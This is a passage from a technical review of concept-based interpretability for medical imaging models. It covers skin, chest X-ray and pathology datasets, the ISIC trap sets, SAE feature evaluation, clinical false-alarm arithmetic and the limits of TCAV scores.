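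PH2, from a Portuguese hospital, covers similar signs in only 200 images. For SkinCon, two dermatologists used 48 terms, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer", to describe ordinary photographs taken without a dermatoscope and across a range of skin tones. Only 22 terms have 50 or more images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 positive examples for extracting a direction. None of these three sets came with artefact labels, although Bissoto and colleagues later added them for 872 of the Atlas images.

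### The ISIC trap set

Artefacts in ISIC 2018 correlate only weakly with the diagnosis. Bissoto (2020), which presented the hand-labelling work, reported correlations with malignancy of 0.10 for rulers, 0.08 for dark corners and −0.13 for patches. Because these correlations are weak, a network that relies on rulers loses little accuracy on an ordinary test set, so the reliance is hard to detect.

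Bissoto and colleagues therefore divided the images to penalise reliance on artefacts. In their "trap sets", an artefact that occurs with malignant lesions in the training images occurs with benign ones in the test images, and vice versa. A network that has learned to associate rulers with melanoma then misclassifies the test images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues use one of these trap sets as the only medical data in *SWORDBENCH*. They took it from the repository of Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, a method for finding and reducing shortcuts during training. It has 1,822 training images and 772 test images, which together make up the full 2,594. The 259 validation images are a subset of the training images, so Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluate their directions on the test images instead. About one lesion in five is malignant in both parts. The reversal is large for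 the four concepts that the benchmark uses:

- Rulers appear in 81% of malignant and 31% of benign training images, but in 8% of malignant and 86% of benign test images.
- Dark corners appear in 61% of malignant and 27% of benign training images, against 7% and 55% in the test images.
- Hair appears in 41% of malignant and 72% of benign training images, against 75% and 34% in the test images.
- Gel bubbles appear in 35% of malignant and 58% of benign training images, against 84% and 27% in the test images.

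The published counts give a correlation between rulers and malignancy of about 0.4 in the training part and −0.7 in the test part. Pooling the two parts gives 0.10, the same as the figure from the workshop. The photographs are unaltered, so the trap comes entirely from how they are divided.

Dividing the images differently can't reverse every association. It can't make patches a sign of malignancy, because only two of the roughly 520 malignant images show one. Patches stay more common on benign lesions in both parts.

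Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the set's eight concept labels to Bissoto and colleagues, whose 2020 paper lists only seven. The extra label, "vasc", presumably stands for visible blood vessels, which dermatologists read as a clinical sign. Vessels are common enough on malignant lesions that their link with the diagnosis could have been reversed between training and test, but it barely changes. They appear in 30% of malignant and 17% of benign images in training, and in 32% and 15% in the test. That would make sense if nobody had included the label when building the trap.

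Zaigrajew and colleagues dropped every concept with fewer than 500 training images. This removed vessels (355 images), gel borders (281), ink (120) and patches (113). Hair (1,192), gel bubbles (975), rulers (741) and dark corners (609) remained. The medical part of the benchmark therefore covers four artefacts and no clinical signs, although experts have outlined five such signs in the same photographs.

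The reversal also affects the concept directions. In the training set, about 40% of the images with a ruler are malignant, compared with about 6% of those without. Zaigrajew and colleagues train on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, but this does not balance the diagnoses within each group. The difference of means for "ruler" will therefore include some of the difference between malignant and benign lesions. In the test set, about 2% of the ruler images are malignant, compared with about 62% of the others, so this malignant component tends to raise the scores of images without a ruler. A high AUC for rulers on this test set is therefore better evidence that the direction separates rulers from malignancy than the same AUC on a random split would be.

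The trap set has five versions, which were meant to differ in strength of bias. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the versions had similar distributions and overlapping images, so they kept only the first. The later version by Bissoto and colleagues, built on ISIC 2019, has an adjustable level of bias. A number between 0 and 1 sets the probability that each image is assigned to the training or test set by the trap procedure rather than at random. The correlation between rulers and the diagnosis is 0.14 in training and 0.16 in the test set at level 0, 0.25 and −0.07 at 0.5, and 0.35 and −0.34 at 1. Researchers can use this version to find the level of bias at which a model starts to fail, which isn't possible with a single extreme split.

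### Chest X-rays

Radiologists write a report for almost every X-ray, and a program can turn those reports into labels with very little work per image, which is why the chest sets are so much larger than the skin sets. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 14 labels. Its labelling program marks each mention of a finding as positive, negative ("no pneumothorax") or uncertain ("possible pneumonia"), and leaves the label blank if the report doesn't mention the finding. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, has the same 14 labels and includes the reports, so researchers can search them for concepts that the original program ignored.

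Before extracting a direction from these labels, the researcher must decide how to treat blank ones. Counting them as "absent" supplies plenty of negatives, but some of those images show the finding even though the report didn't mention it. Using only explicit negatives makes each label more reliable but biases the sample, because radiologists tend to write "no pneumothorax" when they had a reason to look for one.

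Reports also contain little about how the image was taken. A radiologist has no reason to record the left/right marker, so text mining gives labels for signs and almost none for artefacts. The "support devices" label (tubes, lines, pacemakers) is a partial exception. Models can use devices as shortcuts too, since a chest tube treats a collapsed lung and often shows that someone has already made the diagnosis.

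Three radiologists independently read each of VinDr-CXR's 15,000 training images, and its 3,000 test images have labels that five radiologists agreed on. For PadChest, from a Spanish hospital, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a network trained on those labelled the rest. Because the physicians worked from the text, PadChest's labels can also miss findings that the reports don't mention. CheXpert has small validation and test sets that radiologists labelled from the images. The most economical design is probably to extract a direction from a large set with labels mined from reports and test it on expert labels like these.

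How a subset is selected can matter as much as its labels. *Beyond Explanation* uses CheXpert 5×200, which has 200 images for each of five findings, and each image is positive for only one of the five. This gives clean classes for a classification test, but a direction for "fluid around the lung" learned from this subset could partly mean "no enlarged heart", even though real patients often have both. Nicolson and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments, where "red" came to mean "not blue".

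The Pediatric Bone Age set has no concept labels. It appears in this literature because Pahde and colleagues could create the concept themselves by brightening its images.

### Eye, gut, breast and cells

In FGADR, ophthalmologists outlined microaneurysms, bleeding, two kinds of deposit and two kinds of abnormal vessel on 1,842 retinal photographs. IDRiD, from India, has outlines of four of these lesion types on 81 photographs. The much larger EyePACS set has only a severity grade per image, so anyone who trains a network on it needs concept examples from elsewhere. *Translating theory into practice* (Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed, 2023) combines ISIC and EyePACS with SCDB, a synthetic set whose labels come from the program that drew the images.

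In endoscopy, HyperKvasir has labels for findings and landmarks, and Kvasir-Instrument has labels for forceps, snares and other tools. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, extracted directions for "polyp" and "instrument" from a network that separates normal from abnormal images. In their external test set, every abnormal image contained a polyp and no normal image did. The labels "polyp" and "abnormal" are identical on such images, so no experiment on them can distinguish a network that uses polyps from one that uses some other feature of abnormal images. HyperKvasir images also often contain an unlabelled artefact, a small green inset from a device that tracks the endoscope's position.

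Breast imaging has a standard vocabulary, BI-RADS, which radiologists use to describe a lesion's shape, margin and other features. CBIS-DDSM includes these descriptions for masses and calcifications on mammograms. A trained radiologist added labels for 15 BI-RADS concepts to BUS-BRA, a public set of 1,875 breast ultrasound images, for *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026). Only one radiologist labelled each lesion, so it is unknown how often a second would disagree.

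Hospital records can also supply some concept labels. *Beyond Explanation* takes 34 concepts for ovarian ultrasound from clinical metadata at the Mayo Clinic, including fluid in the abdomen and the number of compartments in a cyst. The set has 525 samples, plus 644 for testing on different data, which means many of the concepts must have few positive examples.

Pathology sets more often have outlines than named concepts. If a set outlines every nucleus, a program can compute each one's area, which the regression method in the previous chapter needs. WBCAtt is closer to a conventional concept set. It labels each of 10,298 white blood cells with 11 attributes, such as nucleus shape.

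### Labels without an expert for every image

Expert labels are the best evidence that a clinical sign is present, but they are also the scarcest, so much of the recent work tries to reduce the number needed. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) trains concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and derive the diagnosis from them. When at most 20% of the patients have concept labels, it also uses prior knowledge of how common each concept is in each class. If, say, 70% of malignant tumours and 10% of benign ones have an irregular margin, training pushes the predictions for unlabelled patients towards those rates. This method detected concepts better than a standard model with the same labels. However, it builds the link between concept and diagnosis into the predicted labels, so a concept direction extracted from them could partly represent malignancy, much like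 the ruler direction from the trap set.

Vision-language models can label images without an expert, though how well this works seems to depend on the concept. *S²COPE* (2026) trains such a model to propose descriptive phrases for images. On 29,967 ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without being given the names of artefacts. The researchers used human labels only to choose which groups of phrases to filter on. The filter found images with artefacts at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. At those rates, for every 1,000 images with a patch, it would find 834, miss 166 and wrongly flag about 39 others. The missed images would end up among the negatives, which is tolerable for a difference of means if the patch images are a small minority.

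Brightly coloured stickers are among the easiest targets to label. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* found that vision-language models without task-specific training were not reliable enough for fine-grained tumour concepts. On current evidence, it is reasonable to use such models to label conspicuous artefacts, but they are a poor substitute for a radiologist in labelling concepts such as a tumour's margin.

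The remaining option is to put the concept into the image. This gives a certain label and, if the researcher keeps the original, a counterfactual pair. Timestamps and brightness are easy to add. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, attempt the harder case of clinical signs in the retina:

1. They start from a photograph of a healthy eye.
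2. For a positive example, they cut an outlined lesion from another patient's photograph and paste it in.
3. For a negative example, they paste in a patch of healthy tissue, taken from the same position in another healthy eye.
4. They repeat the pasting several times per image. More patches strengthen the concept but make the picture look less natural.

The third step matters because pasting leaves seams. If only the positive images had seams, the direction could represent "edited image" instead of "microaneurysm". The method needs few expert outlines, and it separates lesions that normally occur together. It can't reproduce the other changes in a diseased eye, so directions from these images still need to be tested on images from real patients.

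*OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026) avoids seams by simulating the whole scene. The team, at the US Food and Drug Administration, models the skin, a growing lesion and the artefact in three dimensions and then renders the image, so a hair is lit by the same light as the skin under it. Their set covers hair, blood vessels, rulers, calibration charts and dark frames, and includes outlines and artefact-free counterparts. Of the eight earlier skin-artefact sets they list, six cover only hair, and the largest of those six has 1,064 examples.

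OASIS could supply images of the same skin with and without a ruler, which the trap set lacks. However, it has its own correlations, because the simulator adds rulers, charts and frames only when the lesion is small, and visible vessels only to lighter skin. A difference of means between images with a ruler and a random selection of images without one would therefore also pick up lesion size. Comparing each image with its own counterpart avoids this. Because the lesions are simulated and have no biopsy results, the set can be used to test whether an edit restores the clean representation, but not whether it restores a correct diagnosis.

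*SynSkin*, a synthetic skin image set that accompanies *ViConEx-Med* (2025), has labels and outlines for the colours in each image. Colour is a clinical sign, and one of the simpler ones to synthesise. For structures such as an irregular pigment network, researchers still depend on small sets that dermatologists labelled by eye.

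## How well do concept directions detect clinical features?

The best-tested concept directions detect some clinical signs with an AUC above 0.9, but scores vary widely from sign to sign. Many studies report only how well a classifier predicts a diagnosis, and it can predict well even if the backbone represents none of the signs a doctor would name. Studies that score each sign separately find that concept directions detect conspicuous structures well but subtle, rare or very small ones much less well. For example, the signs dermatologists use were hard to detect in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network.

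### Gland shapes in prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from Gleason pattern 3 (separate, well-formed glands) to pattern 5 (almost no glands left). Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, scored six of these shapes individually. They used UNI2-h, a backbone for microscope images of tissue, to compute a vector of 1,536 numbers for each square of tissue 0.032 mm wide. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on vectors from 4,048 biopsies. They then continued the training on 812 small tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined the shapes, with a penalty on the number of features used for each shape. This named 69 features. The score for a shape at one spot is the sum of its features' activations, after rescaling.

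The results show how well a few named features can detect these shapes, but not that an SAE finds the shapes without labels, because the outlines influenced the dictionary. A spot counted as positive if at least two of the three pathologists had outlined the shape there. The researchers always tested on samples from pathologists whose outlines they had not used in training.

| Shape | Pattern | AUC | Features linked to this shape more than to any other |
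|---|---|---|---|
| Cords (cancer cells in rows) | 5 | 0.949 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups of cells | 5 | 0.943 | 3 of 12 |
| Well-formed glands | 3 | 0.921 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform glands (with sieve-like holes) | 4 | 0.899 | 20 of 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 0.759 | 10 of 17 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead cells inside a tumour nest) | 5 | 0.719 | 1 of 5 |

The last column shows that most of the features for solid groups also belong to cords, and both shapes are pattern 5. The map for solid groups may therefore mostly detect pattern 5. Its AUC would still be high in that case, because it is measured against all other tissue.

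Comedonecrosis has the lowest and least stable score. Its AUC ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 over seven training runs, while the AUC of every other shape varied by less than 0.01. The pathologists also outlined three other shapes, but on too few spots for Zafeiriou and colleagues to model them reliably.

The choice of negative examples affects these scores as much as it affects the directions. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform map had an AUC of 0.849 across all image patches. Among pattern 4 patches only, where the negatives look similar to cribriform patches, the AUC fell to 0.789, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.629 to 0.963) because the test covered only 21 patients. A network trained directly on the pathologists' outlines did no better (0.822 and 0.746). The scores also depend on which pathologist supplies the reference labels. On 101 new samples, the AUC of a combined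 map for pattern 5 ranged from 0.846 to 0.919 across six pathologists.

### Cell types, with genes as the reference

Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used gene activity as their reference instead of a pathologist's outlines in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*. They used 27 tissue sections from 13 organs on which an instrument had recorded the position of each detected RNA molecule, so the active genes in a patch indicate which cells are there. They defined 52 cell identities by marker genes, and a pathologist checked that the resulting maps made sense.

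For each of 11 backbones, they trained an SAE without labels and merged its features into 3,000 groups. For each cell identity, they then chose the group that followed it most closely, with a penalty for also following other cells. The chosen groups correlated with their cell identities at only 0.21 to 0.37 on average, depending on the backbone, while a linear regression trained with labels reached 0.33 to 0.54. The groups' figures are probably optimistic, because they were chosen as the best of 3,000 on the same patches used for scoring.

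Correlations varied widely between cell types. In the pathology backbones, the correlation was 0.57 for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, which form visible islands, but only 0.02 to 0.04 for mast cells and three other immune types. Labelled regression predicted T cells and B cells clearly better from pathology backbones than from general ones, but the best SAE groups from the two kinds of backbone performed almost equally well. The information was in h but was not concentrated in one group. If an SAE has no feature for a sign, the backbone may still represent it, and a researcher with labels can still try a difference of means or a classifier.

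### What "87.8% of performance" means

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report that ten SAE features can recover up to 87.8% of a backbone's performance. They trained SAEs on 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, using two backbones: BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose successor to DINOv2.

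Classifiers using the full representation h reached an average AUC of 0.907 on BiomedParse and 0.912 on DINOv3. With ten features, they kept 87.8% and 82.4% of those values, or AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already about 55% of the full representation's AUC. Of the AUC above 0.5, the ten features kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

A larger limitation for clinical use is that the scans come from a collection that excludes disease. The classifiers predicted anatomy, such as which organs a slice contains. The 87.8% is therefore evidence that a few features can represent normal anatomy, but it does not show how well they would represent a tumour or a bleed.

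Wesp and colleagues also ran a control with an untrained copy of BiomedParse. Some SAEs reconstructed its random representations with an R² as high as 0.915, but the AUC on the anatomy tasks stayed between 0.606 and 0.651. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features.

### Who approves a feature's name?

Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model, to name their SAE features. For each feature, the model described what five strongly activating images had in common. A second copy of MedGemma received the same images and ranked five descriptions, one of which was correct. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 of 100 expected from guessing.

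This test may be too easy. The 100 features were the ones with the most consistent anatomy, out of thousands. The wrong descriptions belonged to randomly chosen features, so the model could often eliminate them by telling a head MRI from an abdominal CT. The judge also saw no new images, and two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The result supports broad labels such as "abdominal CT" much better than specific ones such as "early kidney tumour". The researchers call evaluation by experts a key next step.

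*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) assigns terms to individual neurons in Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on mammograms and reports. A neuron is one entry of a layer's output, so it corresponds to a direction along one axis. The terms come from a list of 763, of which 369 relate to mammography. Mammo-CLIP scores how well each mammogram matches each term, and each neuron gets the term whose scores best fit its activations. No human labels the images.

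For one neuron, all five top terms contained the word "calcification". A radiologist looked at the five images that activated it most and confirmed three of the terms. "Secretory calcification" did not appear in the images, and a single mammogram cannot show "stable calcification", because "stable" means unchanged since an earlier one. Another neuron responded to breast implants but was labeled "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms cannot show. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the matching sometimes relies on a keyword. The first neuron may well detect calcifications, but doctors need to know the type, since some types are harmless and others suggest cancer.

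By the method's criterion, the network had learned 298 of the 763 terms. A term qualifies if its match with a neuron is at least average for the layer. Some matches are above average in any network, so the count is weak evidence. The list of missed terms is more informative. After near-duplicates were removed, it contained 54 mammography terms, although 24 of them actually belong to ultrasound or MRI. Six others concerned architectural distortion, a pulling of the breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer.

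High accuracy on a diagnosis did not prevent such gaps. A version fine-tuned to find suspicious calcifications reached an AUC of 0.975. Compared with the original, it matched more terms for harmless calcifications and no longer matched "amorphous calcification", a suspicious type.

A clinician's description of the images is more convincing when the clinician isn't given a proposed label to approve. In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) showed a blinded clinical expert groups of images that activated the same SAE features. The expert consistently recognised shared content, such as the opening at the stomach's exit or bile staining. However, the study used only one expert and gives no count of successes and failures. The best answer to the objection is still the method Zafeiriou and colleagues used, which scores the features against several specialists'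 outlines on images that weren't used to choose the features.

### Medical or general pretraining?

Medical pretraining clearly helps with microscope images of tissue, but for other images the benefit depends on the backbone. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared linear classifiers that detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* (Takeda and Sakai, 2026) trained linear support vector machines on eight medical image datasets, three of which appear here.

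| Task | Medical backbones | General backbones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (AUC) | 0.892–0.945 | 0.842–0.866 | *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* |
| 52 cell identities (correlation minus penalty) | 0.299–0.371 | 0.214–0.232 | Vilars and colleagues |
| Breast tumour tissue (accuracy) | UNI 91%, MedSigLIP 87%, BiomedCLIP 86% | LLM2CLIP 87%, DINOv2 85% | Takeda and Sakai |
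| Skin diagnosis, ISIC 2019 (accuracy) | MedSigLIP 77%, MONET 74%, BiomedCLIP 71% | DINOv2 77%, LLM2CLIP 76% | Takeda and Sakai |
| Grade of diabetic eye disease (accuracy) | MedSigLIP 66%, BiomedCLIP 55% | DINOv2 59%, LLM2CLIP 59% | Takeda and Sakai |

Only the first two rows concern features that a concept direction could represent. The others are diagnoses or grades, so they show whether h contains enough information to separate the classes. A backbone could provide that information without representing any particular sign well.

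The pathology results consistently favor pathology backbones over general ones. All eight pathology backbones that Vilars and colleagues tested scored above all three general ones, and the smallest gap was several times the variation between training runs. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found the same for detecting cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, where DINOv3 scored well below the pathology backbones UNI and CONCH. This is unsurprising, because tissue under a microscope looks little like an everyday photograph.

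In the same comparison, DINOv3 did better than BiomedCLIP on a chest X-ray dataset with many findings and slightly worse on pneumonia X-rays. BiomedCLIP was also the weakest medical backbone for detecting an enlarged heart, and several general backbones did better than it on skin images. It was trained on 15 million figures and captions from journal articles. Takeda and Sakai point out that such figures include charts and formulas, and that journals compress their images. A "medical" backbone can therefore be trained on a billion carefully collected tissue patches or on a large scrape of journal pages, and only the first is a strong reason to expect better directions.

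Takeda and Sakai offer a second explanation, that a better text encoder matters more than medical images do. LLM2CLIP, which uses a language model as its text encoder, did well, but DINOv2 tied for first place on skin images without any text encoder.

Medical training also did not stop backbones from grouping breast ultrasound images by the words printed on them, such as "breast" or "axilla" (armpit). General backbones did the same. The direction for a clinical sign can pick up such a word, just as the ruler direction picked up brightness in the earlier example.

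### Small signs in a whole-image vector

A calcified spot on a chest X-ray may be smaller than a single patch, whereas an enlarged heart takes up much of the image. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that the representations lost signal from small lesions. The study used 3,543 chest X-rays with boxes around calcifications, nodules and masses. The typical box covered between about 0.07% and 2% of the image, depending on the type of lesion.

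Averaging concept scores over all patches can hide a small lesion. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and a lesion covering 0.07% of the image occupies about 35 pixels, less than a fifth of one patch. Suppose the lesion raises the score of its own patch by 5, and patch scores otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The lesion then raises the average by only 5/256, or about 0.02, while the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

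| Score used for the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Score of the lesion's own patch | above 0.999 |
| Highest score among the 256 patches | about 0.98 |
| Average over the 256 patches | about 0.59 |

All three rows use the same direction and the same images. Real patches influence one another inside the backbone, so the actual loss may be smaller or larger. Many systems use the extra image-wide token instead of the average. That token could preserve information about a small lesion, but a direction found in patch vectors may not work on it. Lappe and Giese reported in 2025 that in one version of DINOv2 the token can be nearly perpendicular to a weighted average of the patch vectors.

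Patch-level directions also show where the sign is, so a doctor can check the spot. The gland maps of Zafeiriou and colleagues, for example, give a separate score for every 0.032 mm of tissue. The gene study used patches almost four times as wide, and it suggests that immune cells may have scored poorly because many are too small and scattered to dominate a patch.

Scoring each patch separately also has drawbacks. Training usually needs outlines or boxes instead of one label per image, and any of an image's 256 patches can cause a false alarm. In the example, the highest patch score in an image without a lesion is typically about 2.8, so a cut-off of 2, which would be sensible for a single patch, would flag nearly every healthy patient.

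### Flagging unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on two eye conditions will assign one of them even to an eye with a third. Chhetri and colleagues use concept directions to flag such images before anyone relies on the answer:

1. For each class in the training data, they find the 20 SAE features with the highest average activation and add up their directions to get one class direction v.
2. For a new image, they note the predicted class and add a multiple of that class's v to h.
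3. They measure how much the score for the predicted class rises, and flag the image if the rise is large.

The method can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones because a vision transformer rescales h before passing it to the head. Without rescaling, a linear head would make step 2 raise the score by the same amount for every image of a class. In a simplified version, the rescaling gives h a length of 1, the class direction is (1, 0), and the researcher adds 3 units of it. A familiar image with h = (4, 0) moves to (7, 0). Both vectors become (1, 0) after rescaling, so the class score doesn't change. An unfamiliar image with h = (0, 4) moves to (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling, so the class score rises from 0 to 0.6.

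The researchers tested the method by leaving some classes out of the training data and treating them as unfamiliar. They compared the method with 12 existing ones. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the new method wrongly accepts as familiar when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Images | AUC, concept method | AUC, best existing method | Unfamiliar images missed |
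|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 0.796 | 0.841 | 55% |
| Retinal scans | 0.937 | 0.902 | 25% |
| Bowel tissue | 0.953 | 0.947 | 23% |

The method's advantage is clear only on retinal scans. On bowel tissue it leads by 0.006, and Chhetri and colleagues give no confidence intervals. On endoscopy it does worse than Mahalanobis distance, an older technique that measures how far h lies from the average of each training class. The researchers attribute this to the small endoscopy set, which has 800 images per class. Hospitals that want to flag rare conditions often have even fewer images.

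Most of the unfamiliar images showed diseases or tissue types missing from the training data, and they came from the same collections as the familiar images. The experiments did not isolate the effect of a new scanner or hospital. Even in the best case, more than a fifth of the unfamiliar images went unflagged.

### What a score means in a clinic

Suppose a direction detects a sign with 85% sensitivity (it flags 85% of the images with the sign) and 85% specificity (it does not flag 85% of the images without the sign). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93, close to the best results for prostate glands. On a test set in which half the images have the sign, 85% of the flagged images would have it.

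In a clinic where 2% of images have the sign, 10,000 images include 200 with it and 9,800 without. The direction detects 170 of the 200 but also falsely flags 1,470 of the 9,800, or 15%. Only about one in ten of the 1,640 alarms is therefore true. For half the alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98.3%, which under the same assumption means an AUC of about 0.99.

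At least eight findings each appeared in fewer than 2% of the chest X-rays used by *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), so a prevalence of 2% is not unusually low. Performance also varied by finding. A version of RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, averaged 50.4 points, but its scores for individual findings ranged from 9.7 to 84.6. A hospital therefore can't use an average over many findings to estimate how many false alarms to expect for the one it cares about.

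The same direction is more useful for identifying images that are unlikely to show the sign. In the example, 8,360 images do not trigger an alarm, and 30 of them have the sign. That is about 0.4%, compared with 2% of all the images. A hospital could use the scores to decide which images a radiologist reads first, but it could not leave the images without an alarm unread, because those 30 are 15% of all the patients with the sign.

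## Does the model use the features it encodes?

A direction can detect rulers perfectly even if the head doesn't use them. Unused features are probably common, since a backbone trained on millions of varied images represents many things that a particular diagnosis doesn't need.

Researchers test whether the head uses a feature by taking a tiny step along v, taking a large step along v, or editing the image. These tests sometimes give different results.

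### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues use the tiny step. Let f(h) be the model's output for one class, such as "melanoma". For a single image, they compute the directional derivative

S = ∇f(h)·v

where the gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast the output rises with each entry of h. S is the rate at which the output rises as h moves along v. The TCAV score (from "Testing with Concept Activation Vectors") is the share of a class's images for which S is above zero.

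If a tiny step in the "ruler" direction raises the melanoma output for 82 of 100 melanoma photographs, the TCAV score is 0.82. This does not mean that 82 photographs contain a ruler, or that rulers account for 82% of the diagnosis. The score also ignores the size of S, the rate at which the output changes in that direction. If S is +0.01 for 90 photographs and −1 for the other ten, the score is 0.9, but the average of S is about −0.09, so a tiny step towards "ruler" lowers the output on average.

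To reject meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the extraction with new random negatives each time and compute the score for each repeat. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. If 20 repeats average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average is about 27 standard errors from 0.5. If they average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average is 0.9 standard errors from 0.5, and the researcher rejects the concept.

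However, the same 0.55 would be 4.5 standard errors away after 500 repeats, and the concept would pass. Repeats take little compute, so a researcher can make a weak and unstable result significant by running more of them. The test also can't detect a problem with the concept images, because every repeat uses the same ones.

Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on networks whose behaviour they could verify. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. A network that relied on captions would lose accuracy on photographs without them. For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high in all four networks, and so did the TCAV score for the image itself. For cucumbers, both rose as the training captions became less reliable. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, from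 two of the networks. People correctly judged from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

### Signs in the retina and in breast tissue

Kim and colleagues then applied the score to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but also fairly high for a finding labelled "HMA" (apparently bleeding together with microaneurysms), which doctors associate with grade 2. The model often graded these mild cases as 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

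That explanation for the errors is incomplete. A positive derivative for the grade 1 output means that more HMA raises that output, which by itself would push the predictions for these eyes towards the correct grade. HMA could cause the errors only if it raised the grade 2 output even more, which the grade 1 score doesn't measure. The researchers also didn't reduce the HMA component to see whether the errors became less common.

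*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues, 2021) tested six tissue concepts in models that predict three proteins used to choose breast cancer treatment: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2. Laboratories normally detect each protein with a special stain, but the models predict it from ordinary stained tissue, one square millimetre at a time.

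Breast pathologists helped choose the concepts. For each one, the researchers used at least 100 example patches, trained 20 support vector machines to separate them from random patches, and computed TCAV scores on 500 patches of each known class.

| Concept | Predictions it favoured |
|---|---|
| Low-grade cancer | ER-positive, PR-positive, HER2-negative |
| High-grade cancer | PR-negative |
| Lobular cancer (often grows in single rows of cells) | PR-positive, HER2-negative |
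| Cancer still confined to the milk ducts | PR-positive |
| Scar-like tissue around the tumour | PR-positive |
| Immune cells in the tumour | ER-negative |

Several of these results match what pathologists already knew, such as the link between low-grade cancer and ER. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not show that the network uses tumour grade. Low-grade tumours are often ER-positive, so a direction learned from them may partly represent other features of ER-positive tissue.

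The random patches came from all areas of tissue, and about two thirds of the labelled training patches for ER contained no invasive cancer. The "low-grade cancer" direction therefore probably also represents cancer in general, which could raise the outputs for both ER-positive and ER-negative tumours. The difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. The HER2 results need extra caution because the HER2 model classified whole slides poorly (AUC 0.60, compared with 0.86 for ER).

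TCAV can only test concepts that someone proposes. Gamble and colleagues also sorted patches into 25 groups by appearance and asked five pathologists to describe them without seeing the predictions. One group came from mucinous tumours, which contain pools of mucus. The models mostly predicted that these patches were negative for ER and PR, although such tumours are usually positive for both. None of the six concepts covered mucus, so the TCAV analysis could not have revealed this error.

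### How a derivative can mislead

A direction that has picked up a correlated concept can have a misleadingly high TCAV score, as the "red" direction did in Nicolson and colleagues' experiments. In the ISIC trap set, malignancy is about 34 percentage points more common in training images with a ruler than in those without. Suppose malignancy moves h by (3, 0), a ruler moves it by (0, 2), and the head's malignancy output is the first entry of h. The difference of means for "ruler" is then (0.34 × 3, 2), or about (0.45, 0.89) after scaling to length 1. The derivative of the malignancy output along this direction is 0.45 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.0 even though rulers have no effect on the output. New random negatives from the same set would give nearly the same direction, so the concept would also pass the t-test.

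The TCAV score can also miss a feature that the model relies on, because a derivative measures only the effect of a tiny step. Suppose the head adds an image's ruler score to the malignancy output, but never adds more than 1. For a photograph with a ruler score of 2, a tiny step doesn't change the output, so S is zero and the photograph doesn't count towards the TCAV score. But removing the ruler would lower the output by 1. If every melanoma photograph had a ruler score above 1, the TCAV score would be 0 even though the ruler might decide every diagnosis.

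With a linear head, the gradient is the same for every image, so each direction has a score of either 0 or 1. A random direction is equally likely to get either. A score of 1 from one direction is therefore weak evidence, however many images it is computed from.

### Polyps and instruments

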